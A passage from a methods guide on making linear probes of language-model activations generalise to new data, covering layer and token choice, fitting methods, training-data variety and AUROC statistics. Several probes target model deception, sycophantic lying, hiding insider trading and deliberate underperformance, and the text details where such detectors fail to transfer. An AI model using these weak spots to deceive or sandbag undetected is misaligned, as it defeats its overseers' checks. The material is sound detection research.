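Using all layers instead of one raised the ID AUROC of logistic regression by 0.013 and its OOD AUROC by 0.047. The OOD gain varied by dataset. AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.965 on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but only from 0.754 to 0.767 on BeaverTails.

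When Sim and Park removed the features that describe how the scores move between layers, the OOD AUROC stayed at 0.898. The remaining features mostly record which side of the boundary a prompt is on and how far away it is. Combining layers may therefore work mostly by averaging out the errors of individual layers. It may also help because the single layer was chosen on other benchmarks and was sometimes a bad choice for the new one. A comparison with the single layer that scores best on the new benchmark would separate these two explanations.

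However, a combined probe doesn't show where in the model the information is, and it has no single direction to compare with other probes. This hardly matters for a detector, but a single layer is easier to interpret when studying representations.

### Which tokens to read

A text has one label but many activations at each layer, one for each token. The simplest options are to use the last token's activation, to average the activations over several tokens, or to train on every token's activation, giving each the label of the whole text.

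At test time, a linear probe gives the same result whether you average the activations or the scores:

$$w^\top\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w^\top h_t + b\right).$$

In training the options differ, because each gives the classifier different vectors to fit and so leads to a different $w$.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to use. It adds a second vector $q$, trained together with $w$, and replaces the equal weights with

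$$a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q^\top h_u}}.$$

Because the weights depend on the activations, the score is no longer a linear function of them.

Ying and colleagues compared the three simple options for training, always averaging over the reply's tokens at test time. They chose to train on the average, again based on mean cross-domain AUROC on FLEED.

Stacey and colleagues reached the same choice for predicting whether an answer is correct. These are their prediction-rejection ratios for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

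| Tokens | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Random token of the answer | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average over prompt and answer | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The first two rows differ noticeably only when the training data come from a different task. Across all six models, the mean different-task score was 0.20 when averaging over the answer and 0.08 when using only its last token, while the mean leave-one-out score was 0.27 for both. Including the prompt made the scores worse because its tokens come before the answer, so their activations can reflect how hard the question is but not what the model went on to answer.

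Mean pooling isn't always best, though. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours, and the methods' ranking depended on where the evidence appeared in the text.

For the high-stakes concept, the test data were real conversations, in which any sentence could reveal that a lot was at stake. Logistic regression with mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.774, and attention pooling had 0.755. The two last-token probes had 0.687 and 0.686.

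The order was reversed for sycophancy. In that dataset, a user states a belief and the assistant replies with a fixed phrase that ends in its own answer, such as the name of a country. Sycophantic and candid replies differ only at the end, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference with words they share. A difference-of-means probe on the last token did best on the OOD test about arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes came last. Attention pooling stayed close to the top on both behaviours, so it is a reasonable choice when you don't know which tokens will hold the evidence.

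For deception, the type of classifier mattered as much as the tokens. On the two OOD sets together, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean pooling but 0.571 on the last token. Difference of means scored 0.696 on the last token.

Some tokens have to be left out before pooling. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the system prompt tells the model that it is an honest or a deceptive assistant. A probe applied to those tokens only has to detect the word "deceptive", so Bajwa and Poesio used only tokens from the assistant's reply. They also dropped the formatting tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. In the high-stakes training data, formatting tokens made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes.

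The token position should also be the same in training and testing. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes at an appended "True" or "False", then applied them at the end of the answer with nothing appended. On Gemma-2-2B, the neural network probe still had an AUROC of 0.70. On Qwen2.5-3B, none of the four types of probe did significantly better than chance, even though the questions came from the same dataset.

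### How choosing a layer can inflate the result

If a researcher computes the OOD AUROC at all 32 layers of a model and reports the highest, that figure will tend to be too high for two reasons.

First, noise can inflate the best layer's AUROC when the test set is small. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception sets has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. On a set of that size, the AUROC of a probe with no ranking ability varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so 32 layers amount to fewer than 32 independent tries. If they amount to ten, the best layer has an expected AUROC of about 0.62 even with no signal. With 500 examples per class, the expected AUROC would be 0.53.

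Picking the layer that scores best on the test data inflates the result even when the test set is large, because layers really do differ in how well they suit a particular dataset. The choice uses test labels, which somebody applying the probe to new data won't have. In the sweep by Stacey and colleagues, the layer of Gemma-2-9B with the best ID score had a different-task score of 0.21, while the layer with the best different-task score had 0.27. Reporting 0.27 would overstate what a user could expect. The same applies to choosing the tokens, the type of probe or the strength of regularisation.

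The studies in this section differ in how far they avoid the problem:

| Study | How the layer was chosen | Overlap with the reported OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Mean cross-domain AUROC on FLEED | Yes for FLEED, no for the other sets |
| Uselis and Oh | Accuracy on shifted validation pictures | Same kind of shift, different pictures |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Held-out TriviaQA data | None |
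| Bajwa and Poesio | Cross-validation on the training data | None |
| Sim and Park | Validation within the six training benchmarks | None |
| Stacey and colleagues | Middle and last layers both reported | No choice made in the main comparison |

Ying and colleagues are the clearest case of choosing a layer using domains on which they also report results. This probably inflates their FLEED scores only slightly, since they compared only about 16 layers and averaged over several pairs of large datasets. It doesn't inflate their scores on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, where FLEED probes fail, because they didn't use those sets to choose the layer. If anything, a layer tuned for FLEED could make the failure look worse than it would at another layer.

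Uselis and Oh used separate pictures for the final test, so chance differences between layers don't inflate their accuracies. But their method assumes access to some labelled examples of the new distribution. Bajwa and Poesio point out a smaller bias in their own procedure. They chose each layer with a mean-pooled difference-of-means probe, which gives that probe a slight advantage over the others they tested at that layer.

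### Separate data for training, selection and testing

Researchers can choose a layer by transfer without inflating the final result if they assign separate whole datasets to training the probe, choosing the layer and final testing before computing any AUROCs. Splitting one OOD dataset between layer choice and final testing isn't enough to support a claim about unseen datasets, because both halves share the same topic, format and shortcuts.

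1. Train a probe on the training datasets for every candidate combination of layer and tokens. Keep some of these examples back for the ID AUROC.
2. Compute the AUROC of each candidate on the selection datasets, which should be OOD and differ from the training data in roughly the way the final test will. Average over the datasets and choose the best candidate. If several neighbouring layers are about equally good, take one from the middle of the group, because an isolated peak is more likely to be noise.
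3. Fix every choice, and then compute the AUROC on the final test datasets once.

For a truth probe, this could mean training on statements about cities, selecting on statements about chemical elements and on negated statements, and testing on the model's own answers to trivia questions. If a disappointing test result leads to a new choice of layer, the trivia questions have become selection data, and the next result needs another test set.

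With only a few datasets, researchers can rotate which ones they use for training, layer selection and testing. If they have five, they can set one aside for testing, train on three of the remaining four, and evaluate each layer on the fourth. They repeat this until each of the four has served once for selection. They then choose the layer with the best average, retrain at that layer on all four, and test on the fifth. The whole procedure is repeated with a different test dataset each time. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, and a paper should report this, since large differences mean that the choice isn't stable.

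The curve of final-test AUROC across all layers is still worth publishing, as long as the main reported number comes from the layer chosen beforehand. The target-trained probe, which serves as the ceiling, should use the same layer and tokens. If it uses its own best layer, the gap between the two probes combines the AUROC lost to a poor direction with the AUROC lost to a poor layer.

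## Training the probe

After choosing the datasets, layer and tokens, a researcher fits the direction $w$ to the training activations. Many directions separate the training classes almost perfectly, and they can give very different AUROCs on a new dataset. The fitting method and the amount, variety and labelling of the training data determine which direction the researcher gets.

### Three ways to fit a direction

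Written as a formula, the difference-of-means direction is

$$w_{\text{DoM}} = \delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations of the positive and negative training examples.

The Fisher direction, which comes from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), also accounts for the spread within each class:

$$w_{\text{Fisher}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance of the activations, pooled over both classes. Of all directions, this one has the largest gap between the class means relative to the within-class standard deviation.

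Logistic regression with an L2 penalty chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The sum is small when the examples have scores on the correct side of zero. The penalty discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The methods differ mainly in how they treat directions along which the activations vary little. Suppose we rotate the axes so that activations within a class vary independently along each one. Let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation within a class along axis $j$, and $\delta_j$ the gap between the class means. The weight on that axis is $\delta_j$ for difference of means and $\delta_j/\sigma_j^2$ for the Fisher direction. Difference of means therefore gives a small gap a small weight, while the Fisher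 direction can give it a very large weight if the activations barely vary along that axis.

Logistic regression usually finds a direction between the difference of means and the Fisher direction. Separating the classes along a low-variance axis takes a large weight, which the penalty discourages, so the direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty strength $\lambda$ grows. It approaches the Fisher direction when $\lambda$ is small, data is plentiful, and the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance.

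Here is an example with two axes. On the wide axis, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 4. On the narrow axis, they are 0.5 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5. Difference of means gives the axes weights of 2 and 0.5, while the Fisher direction gives them 0.125 and 2. If everything is normally distributed, the AUROCs are:

| Test data | Difference of means | Fisher direction |
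|---|---|---|
| Same as the training data | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| No gap on the narrow axis | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| No gap on the wide axis | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The Fisher direction does better than difference of means in-distribution. It also transfers well out of distribution if the narrow axis represents the concept, but difference of means is safer if that axis represents a quirk of the training data.

In *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), the blogger mishajw trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The post measures each probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. The probe that generalised best used difference of means and averaged 92.8%. Most methods did about equally well, but LDA was clearly worse. A researcher behind *The Geometry of Truth* commented that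 in their experiments LDA had helped in-distribution but generalised worse than difference of means. Each probe in the post had only 400 training questions for activations with 5,120 entries, so LDA's covariance estimates must have been poor, and it might do better with more data.

### More dimensions than examples

Probes usually have more weights than training examples. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, while most of the FLEED sets provide about 1,200 claims to train it on. With so few examples, some direction will almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the probe has found anything.

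When the training classes can be separated perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, because making a separating $w$ longer always improves the fit. The Fisher formula fails when the examples don't vary at all in some directions, because $\Sigma$ then has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\gamma$ to every variance, which changes the weight on axis $j$ to $\delta_j/(\sigma_j^2+\gamma)$. A large $\gamma$ brings the result close to difference of means.

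Among the directions that fit the training data, the L2 penalty favours those with small weights. It also sets the weight to zero in any direction where the training examples don't vary, so new variation there in OOD data can't affect the scores. But the penalty applies in the same way whether a low-variance axis carries the concept or a quirk of the dataset.

When Ying and colleagues tuned their probe on FLEED, logistic regression transferred better than difference of means and LDA. They then tried penalties of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-2}$, 1, 100 and 10,000, and chose $10^{-4}$.

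The penalty can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. In the Llama models, Ying and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic lying and for other kinds of truth were less similar in the chat version than in the base version. In two Qwen models, they found this only with a penalty of 1, not with $10^{-4}$. A comparison between models should therefore include results for several penalties.

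Values of $\lambda$ from different papers aren't directly comparable. Multiplying all activations by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by 100, and some software sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it. Many researchers first standardise each entry of the activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This also changes which directions are penalised most. They should compute the means and standard deviations on the training data and apply the same values to the test data, because recomputing them on the test data would adjust the trained probe to that dataset.

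### More data of the same kind

Collecting more examples from the same dataset improves in-distribution results but may not help on new data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* varied the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000. All the training lies came from instructions to deceive, while the test lies were of other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes.

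Probes trained on all the data, with access to all the hidden layers the study used, had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data and 0.67 on new kinds. When probes had access to hidden layers, more data lowered the AUROC on new kinds of lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. The AUROC on new kinds was steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while the in-distribution AUROC kept rising. But more data helped on one kind of lie for Gemma and on another for Qwen.

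The researchers suggest that larger datasets let the probe fit details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. The results for Llama are consistent with this explanation. The drop from the in-distribution AUROC was smallest, at 0.18, on a set where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. It was largest, at 0.49, on a set where the model chooses a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions.

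Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC on new kinds of lies by 0.030 on average, and in-distribution AUROC by 0.023. These gains are small, and linear probes can't be enlarged this way because their size depends only on the length of the activation.

Stacey and colleagues also found little benefit from using more training examples. When they repeated part of the ProbeDrift experiments with two or four times as many, the results were similar.

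### Which labels to train on

For probes that predict whether an answer is correct, somebody or something has to grade the training answers. Stacey and colleagues compared their usual automatic scorer with a language model. These are their prediction-rejection ratios for Llama-3.1-8B when the scorer graded the test answers:

| Answers | Grader in training | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
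|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Scorer | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Short | Language model | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Long | Scorer | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Long | Language model | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

The choice hardly matters for short answers. The 0.04 gain in the leave-one-out setting is about as large as the variation between training runs.

The two graders seem to measure different things on the long answers, which come from PubMedQA. A probe trained on the language model's grades ranks answers no better than chance when tested against the scorer's grades, even in-distribution. Changing the grader between training and testing can therefore look like a failure to generalise. Scores on PubMedQA were higher when a language model graded both the training and the test answers. This shows that the activations predict the language model's grades much better than the scorer's, though not which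 grader is closer to the truth. Researchers can regrade a sample of the test answers with the training grader before attributing a low result to distribution shift.

### Mixing datasets

Training on several datasets should make it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of any one of them. To test whether this helps on new data, the test domain has to stay out of the mixture. (Joint training with the test domain included tests something else, namely whether one direction can work for every domain.)

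Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers. They trained on 41 of them, covering 14 tasks, and tested on eight datasets from three other tasks: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Their probes for Llama-2-7B-chat read the last token's outputs from selected attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. To select the heads, they trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads and kept the one or two most accurate for each training dataset. Mean accuracy on the eight test datasets was as follows:

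| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The baseline of asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%, which was better than the probe trained on TruthfulQA but worse than the probes trained on 41 datasets.

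Part of the improvement may come from replacing TruthfulQA, which has unusual cues such as the negations in its true answers. But accuracy also tended to rise as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from 1 to 14. The amount of data doesn't explain the gain, because ten examples from each dataset, or about 410 in total, did about as well as up to 800 from each. (These are accuracies, so misplaced thresholds may explain some of the low scores.)

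Logistic regression gained far more than difference of means from having the test dataset in the training data, but did slightly worse on new tasks. The gap on new tasks was larger in Mistral-7B, where logistic regression scored 72.2% and difference of means scored 77.1%. This is the trade-off in the example with two axes, although difference of means didn't come out best in Ying and colleagues' comparison. Fitting both probes and comparing them on the selection datasets takes very little compute.

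ProbeDrift held the number of training examples constant, which makes the effect of mixing datasets easier to isolate. On short answers, probes trained on nine datasets from both tasks transferred better than probes trained on a single question-answering dataset, but training on three summarisation datasets did no better than training on one, allowing for noise. Mixing may help partly because a mixture of more datasets is more likely to include something similar to the test data.

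### Variety in the instructions

More datasets don't add much variety if they differ only in subject. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied deception probes trained on pairs of instructions. The model's reply is the same factual statement in both examples of a pair, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", but the system prompt tells the model to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe uses the activations over the reply to predict which prompt the model received. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the completed statement was true.

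One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and tokens, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0% and the set of facts for 4.5%.

These shares depend on the options tried. The prompts covered very different behaviours, from white lies to forgery, but nearly all the training sets consisted of short factual statements, and the three layers were all in the middle or later part of the model. The result suggests that replacing facts about animals with facts about history won't improve a deception probe much, while changing the kind of deception might. It doesn't show that training data are unimportant in general. Each probe learned from one prompt pair, so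 the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of pairs would do better.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, along with controls and variations in wording, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own deceptive and honest answers:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
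| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The researchers chose the single probe using 50 examples from each of three test datasets, which they then left out of the test. The gain of 0.108 in the last row overestimates transfer because they picked each winner after seeing its test result.

Two further checks suggest that matching the probe to the kind of deception has some value. In the first, the probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, although choosing a probe this way still requires labels from the test dataset. The second used new test data generated for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so the matching probe was known in advance. The matching probe beat the generic probe on 12 of the 16 and was among the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Even the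 AUROC of 0.797 is far below that of probes trained on the target dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

### Probing sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can also try to exclude features that don't transfer by limiting what the probe reads, instead of changing the training data. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to rebuild each activation from a small number of learned features. It may learn over 100,000 features in total, and people can describe what many of them mean, such as "mentions of living rooms".

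Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on such features as follows:

1. Take the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and compute its SAE features.
2. For each feature, find the difference between its mean on positive and on negative training examples.
3. Keep the features with the largest absolute differences, for example the top 128.
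4. Fit a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

The result isn't a linear probe on the activation, because the SAE sets weak features to zero.

Ordinary logistic regression generalised better on average than these probes across eight datasets with shifted test data. Three of the shifts translated the text into another language, three changed the names or characters in it, and two used harder versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment.

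One probing task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was strongest for English and inactive for French. The feature would have seemed ideal for the task from its description, but nothing in the description showed that it was mostly limited to English.

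A language model ranked eight features by relevance so that the ones that looked spurious could be removed. In two tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost under the distribution shift. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that didn't carry over to the new data.

### Selecting principal components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had more success with principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. They trained on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B could lie, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses. Their method has five steps:

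1. Average each response's activations at layer 15 and standardise them.
2. Find the 100 principal components with the highest variance.
3. For each component, show a language model the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. Ask it to describe the contrast and to rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for matters of wording.
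4. Do this twice and keep the components that get the highest rating both times. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.
5. Fit a logistic regression using only these 19 components.

None of this uses the test data. To find out how well any selection could do, the researchers also ran a search that did use test labels. It added one component at a time, always the one that most improved AUROC on part of the test dataset, while the weights still came from the role-playing data. They then scored the result on the rest of the test dataset. The AUROCs on two test sets were:

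| Probe | Hiding insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 selected components | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Search using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The selection closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the label-based search on the first dataset, and 25% on the second. It closed 76% and 21% of the gap between the full activations and the target-trained probe. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little to gain.

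Most of the components that transferred were not ones the ordinary probe relied on. Nine of the ten components that contributed most to the probe's scores were among the 12 with the highest variance. For insider trading, ten of the 13 components found by the label-based search ranked below the top 20 in variance. Giving all low-variance directions more weight probably wouldn't improve transfer, though, since LDA does this and transferred poorly in the 2024 comparison.

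The language model's ratings were only a rough guide. It gave a 6 to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, a distinction that could plausibly matter in many kinds of deception. Another component, which contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of projects, got only a 3, but the label-based search chose it for both test sets in the table.

Yoo and Skapars found that their 19 selected components did better on both test sets in the table than the 19 with the highest variance or the 81 they had left out. They didn't test random sets of 19, so part of the gain could come from using fewer components and avoiding some of the misleading high-variance ones. The results also come from one model and one small training set. Anyone trying the method on another concept should include random sets of the same size as a control.

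## Computing the AUROC and testing it against chance

Once the probe is trained, computing its OOD AUROC takes a few lines of code. Interpreting the result takes more work, because on some test data almost any direction can get a high AUROC. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the probe, including its sign.
2. Score every example in the OOD datasets.
3. Compute one AUROC per dataset.
4. Attach an interval to each AUROC.
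5. Compare it with the AUROCs that arbitrary directions reach on the same examples.
6. Compare it with the AUROC of a target-trained probe, meaning one trained on the test dataset's own distribution.

### Freezing and scoring

The training labels should determine the probe's sign. A researcher who picks the better sign after seeing the test labels can never report an AUROC below 0.5, and with 50 examples per class, a probe with no ranking ability would average about 0.55. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), which compares uncertainty scores for language models, prevents this in its protocol by never using AUROC to choose a score's sign. Researchers should report results below 0.5, which are common when deception probes transfer, without flipping the sign.

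The test texts must also go through the model in the same way as the training texts. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, describes an easy mistake, in which the tokeniser added a second start-of-text marker after the chat template had already inserted one. With the duplicate, a probe on Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.534. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the layer that the selection rule chose.

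### One AUROC per dataset

Pooling several datasets into one AUROC can hide a good result. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| Data | Positives | Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| Dataset B | 13, 14 | 11, 12 | 1.0 |
| Both pooled | 3, 4, 13, 14 | 1, 2, 11, 12 | 0.75 |

The probe scores every positive above every negative within each dataset, but all its scores are 10 points higher in B than in A, perhaps because B's texts are longer. Pooling the datasets gives 16 pairs of a positive and a negative. The probe misorders the four pairs that combine a positive from A with a negative from B, so the pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

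Pooling datasets can also make a useless probe look good. Suppose a probe gives every example in one dataset a score of 10 and every example in another a score of 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each dataset. If the datasets are the same size, and 90% of the examples in the first and 10% of those in the second are positive, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe has only learned to tell the datasets apart.

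*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a formula that covers both cases:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{diff}}},$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of correctly ordered pairs within a group, $A_{\text{diff}}$ is the share across groups, and the $N$s count the pairs. The groups in that study are questions, each of which a model attempted several times. One measure of the model's certainty ordered 58.3% of pairs correctly when both attempts were at the same question and 80.1% when they were at different questions. Since about 99% of the pairs were of the second kind, the pooled AUROC was 0.799. The measure was mostly separating easy questions from hard ones.

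Pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out. That paper instead uses the unweighted average of the AUROCs on its separate test sets. This average is also a reasonable summary for a probe if the individual AUROCs are reported with it.

### The standard error

An AUROC from 100 examples would come out somewhat differently on another 100. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error for this variation. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, it is

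$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. They enter the formula because the pairs overlap: a single positive with an unusually low score spoils many pairs at once. You can estimate both from the data or use the approximations

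$$Q_1\approx\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2\approx\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Take an AUROC of 0.75 with 50 examples per class. Then $A^2=0.5625$, $Q_1=0.6$ and $Q_2\approx0.6429$, so

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1875+49\times0.0375+49\times0.0804}{2500}}\approx0.049.$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.65 to 0.85. If the 2,500 pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.009.

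The smaller class limits the precision:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.090 |

A test set of 1,000 examples with only ten positives is therefore less informative than a balanced set of 100.

For a test against 0.5, the standard error should be the one that would apply if the true AUROC were 0.5, which is how GraphPad's statistics software computes its p-value. The formula then simplifies to $\sqrt{(n_++n_-+1)/(12\,n_+n_-)}$, or 0.058 with 50 examples per class. An AUROC of 0.75 is 4.3 of these standard errors above 0.5, so chance in the choice of test examples is a very unlikely explanation. (As explained below, this is a weaker conclusion than it sounds.)

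Statistical packages offer other formulas. Stata's *roctab* command, for example, defaults to a 1988 method by DeLong and colleagues. The choice of formula usually matters less than whether the examples are independent, which all the standard formulas assume.

### Resampling in clusters

Test examples are often related. A dataset may contain several answers to one question, several claims about one person, or one statement in four paraphrases. Suppose a test set has 50 distinct statements per class, each in four paraphrases that get nearly the same score. The formula, applied to 200 examples per class, gives a standard error of 0.024. Because the paraphrases add almost no information, the true standard error is close to 0.049.

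A clustered bootstrap takes account of this:

1. Group the examples that belong together, such as all claims about one person.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the data, with replacement, and keep every example in each group drawn. Some groups will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the AUROC on the resulting examples.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

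A true statement and its matched false statement should stay in the same group, even though they have opposite labels. Groups can also span datasets. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), 152 of 5,514 patients were in more than one test cohort, and the researchers resampled each of them jointly across cohorts. *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides code for a 1997 method by Obuchowski that uses a formula instead of resampling.

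Clustering makes little difference when most groups contain a single example of the rarer class. In Yen's study, 67 positive claims came from 63 people. One 95% interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without it.

If a probe separates the test classes perfectly, every bootstrap resample gives an AUROC of exactly 1.0. The interval then has zero width, even with five examples per class, so it doesn't show the uncertainty from a small test set. The bootstrap also keeps the probe fixed, so the interval leaves out the variation that would come from retraining on a different sample of the training data. Researchers can measure that variation by repeating the training on different samples.

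### Why arbitrary directions can do well

The interval measures the uncertainty that comes from sampling the test examples. It doesn't show whether the probe's direction is better than a random one, and random directions can have AUROCs far from 0.5.

Their average is 0.5, because for every direction with an AUROC of 0.8, the opposite direction has an AUROC of 0.2, and both are equally likely to be drawn. But their spread depends on the test data. If the scores in each class are normally distributed and the classes have equal weight in the pooled variance, the AUROC of a direction $w$ is

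$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad s=\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ are the same quantities as in the Fisher direction, now computed on the test data. The quantity $s$ is the signal-to-noise ratio: the gap between the classes along $w$, divided by the spread within them.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, works out what to expect from a random direction. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the squared gap along it averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$ and the variance averages $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. The $d$ cancels:

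$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

If $s$ varies roughly normally from one random direction to the next, this ratio gives the range of AUROCs:

| $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ | Middle 95% of random directions |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

These ranges leave out sampling error, so collecting more test examples of the same kind won't narrow them. They are widest when the two classes differ in many ways, such as topic, format and length, because a random direction then picks up a little of each difference.

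The formula is only a rough guide. On Noël's data, it predicted that a random direction would have an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, ignoring the sign, but the measured average was 0.599. The ratio varied by a factor of eight between models, while the measured AUROC hardly changed. Drawing random directions and measuring their AUROCs is better than relying on the formula.

### Drawing the null

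The null distribution is the distribution of AUROCs from arbitrary directions. There are several ways to generate it, depending on what "arbitrary" means.

- **Isotropic directions.** Draw each entry of $w$ from a standard normal distribution, so that no direction is favoured.
- **Covariance-matched directions.** Draw $w$ from a normal distribution with the covariance of some set of activations. This favours directions along which the activations vary a lot.
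- **Shuffled-label probes.** Shuffle the labels of the training data, retrain the probe, and apply it to the test data with its real labels.

The second and third options are closely related, because shuffling the labels and taking a difference of means gives directions with approximately the covariance of the training activations. If the training data come in pairs, the shuffle should swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, so that the null uses the same estimator as the real probe.

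Shuffling the test labels while keeping the probe fixed tests only whether the scores are related to the labels. Many random directions would pass that test. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that orders social roles from individuals to large institutions. The evidence that the direction ordered the roles was strong when the researchers kept the direction fixed and shuffled the labels, but weaker when they rebuilt it from shuffled labels each time.

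With $K$ random directions, the p-value is

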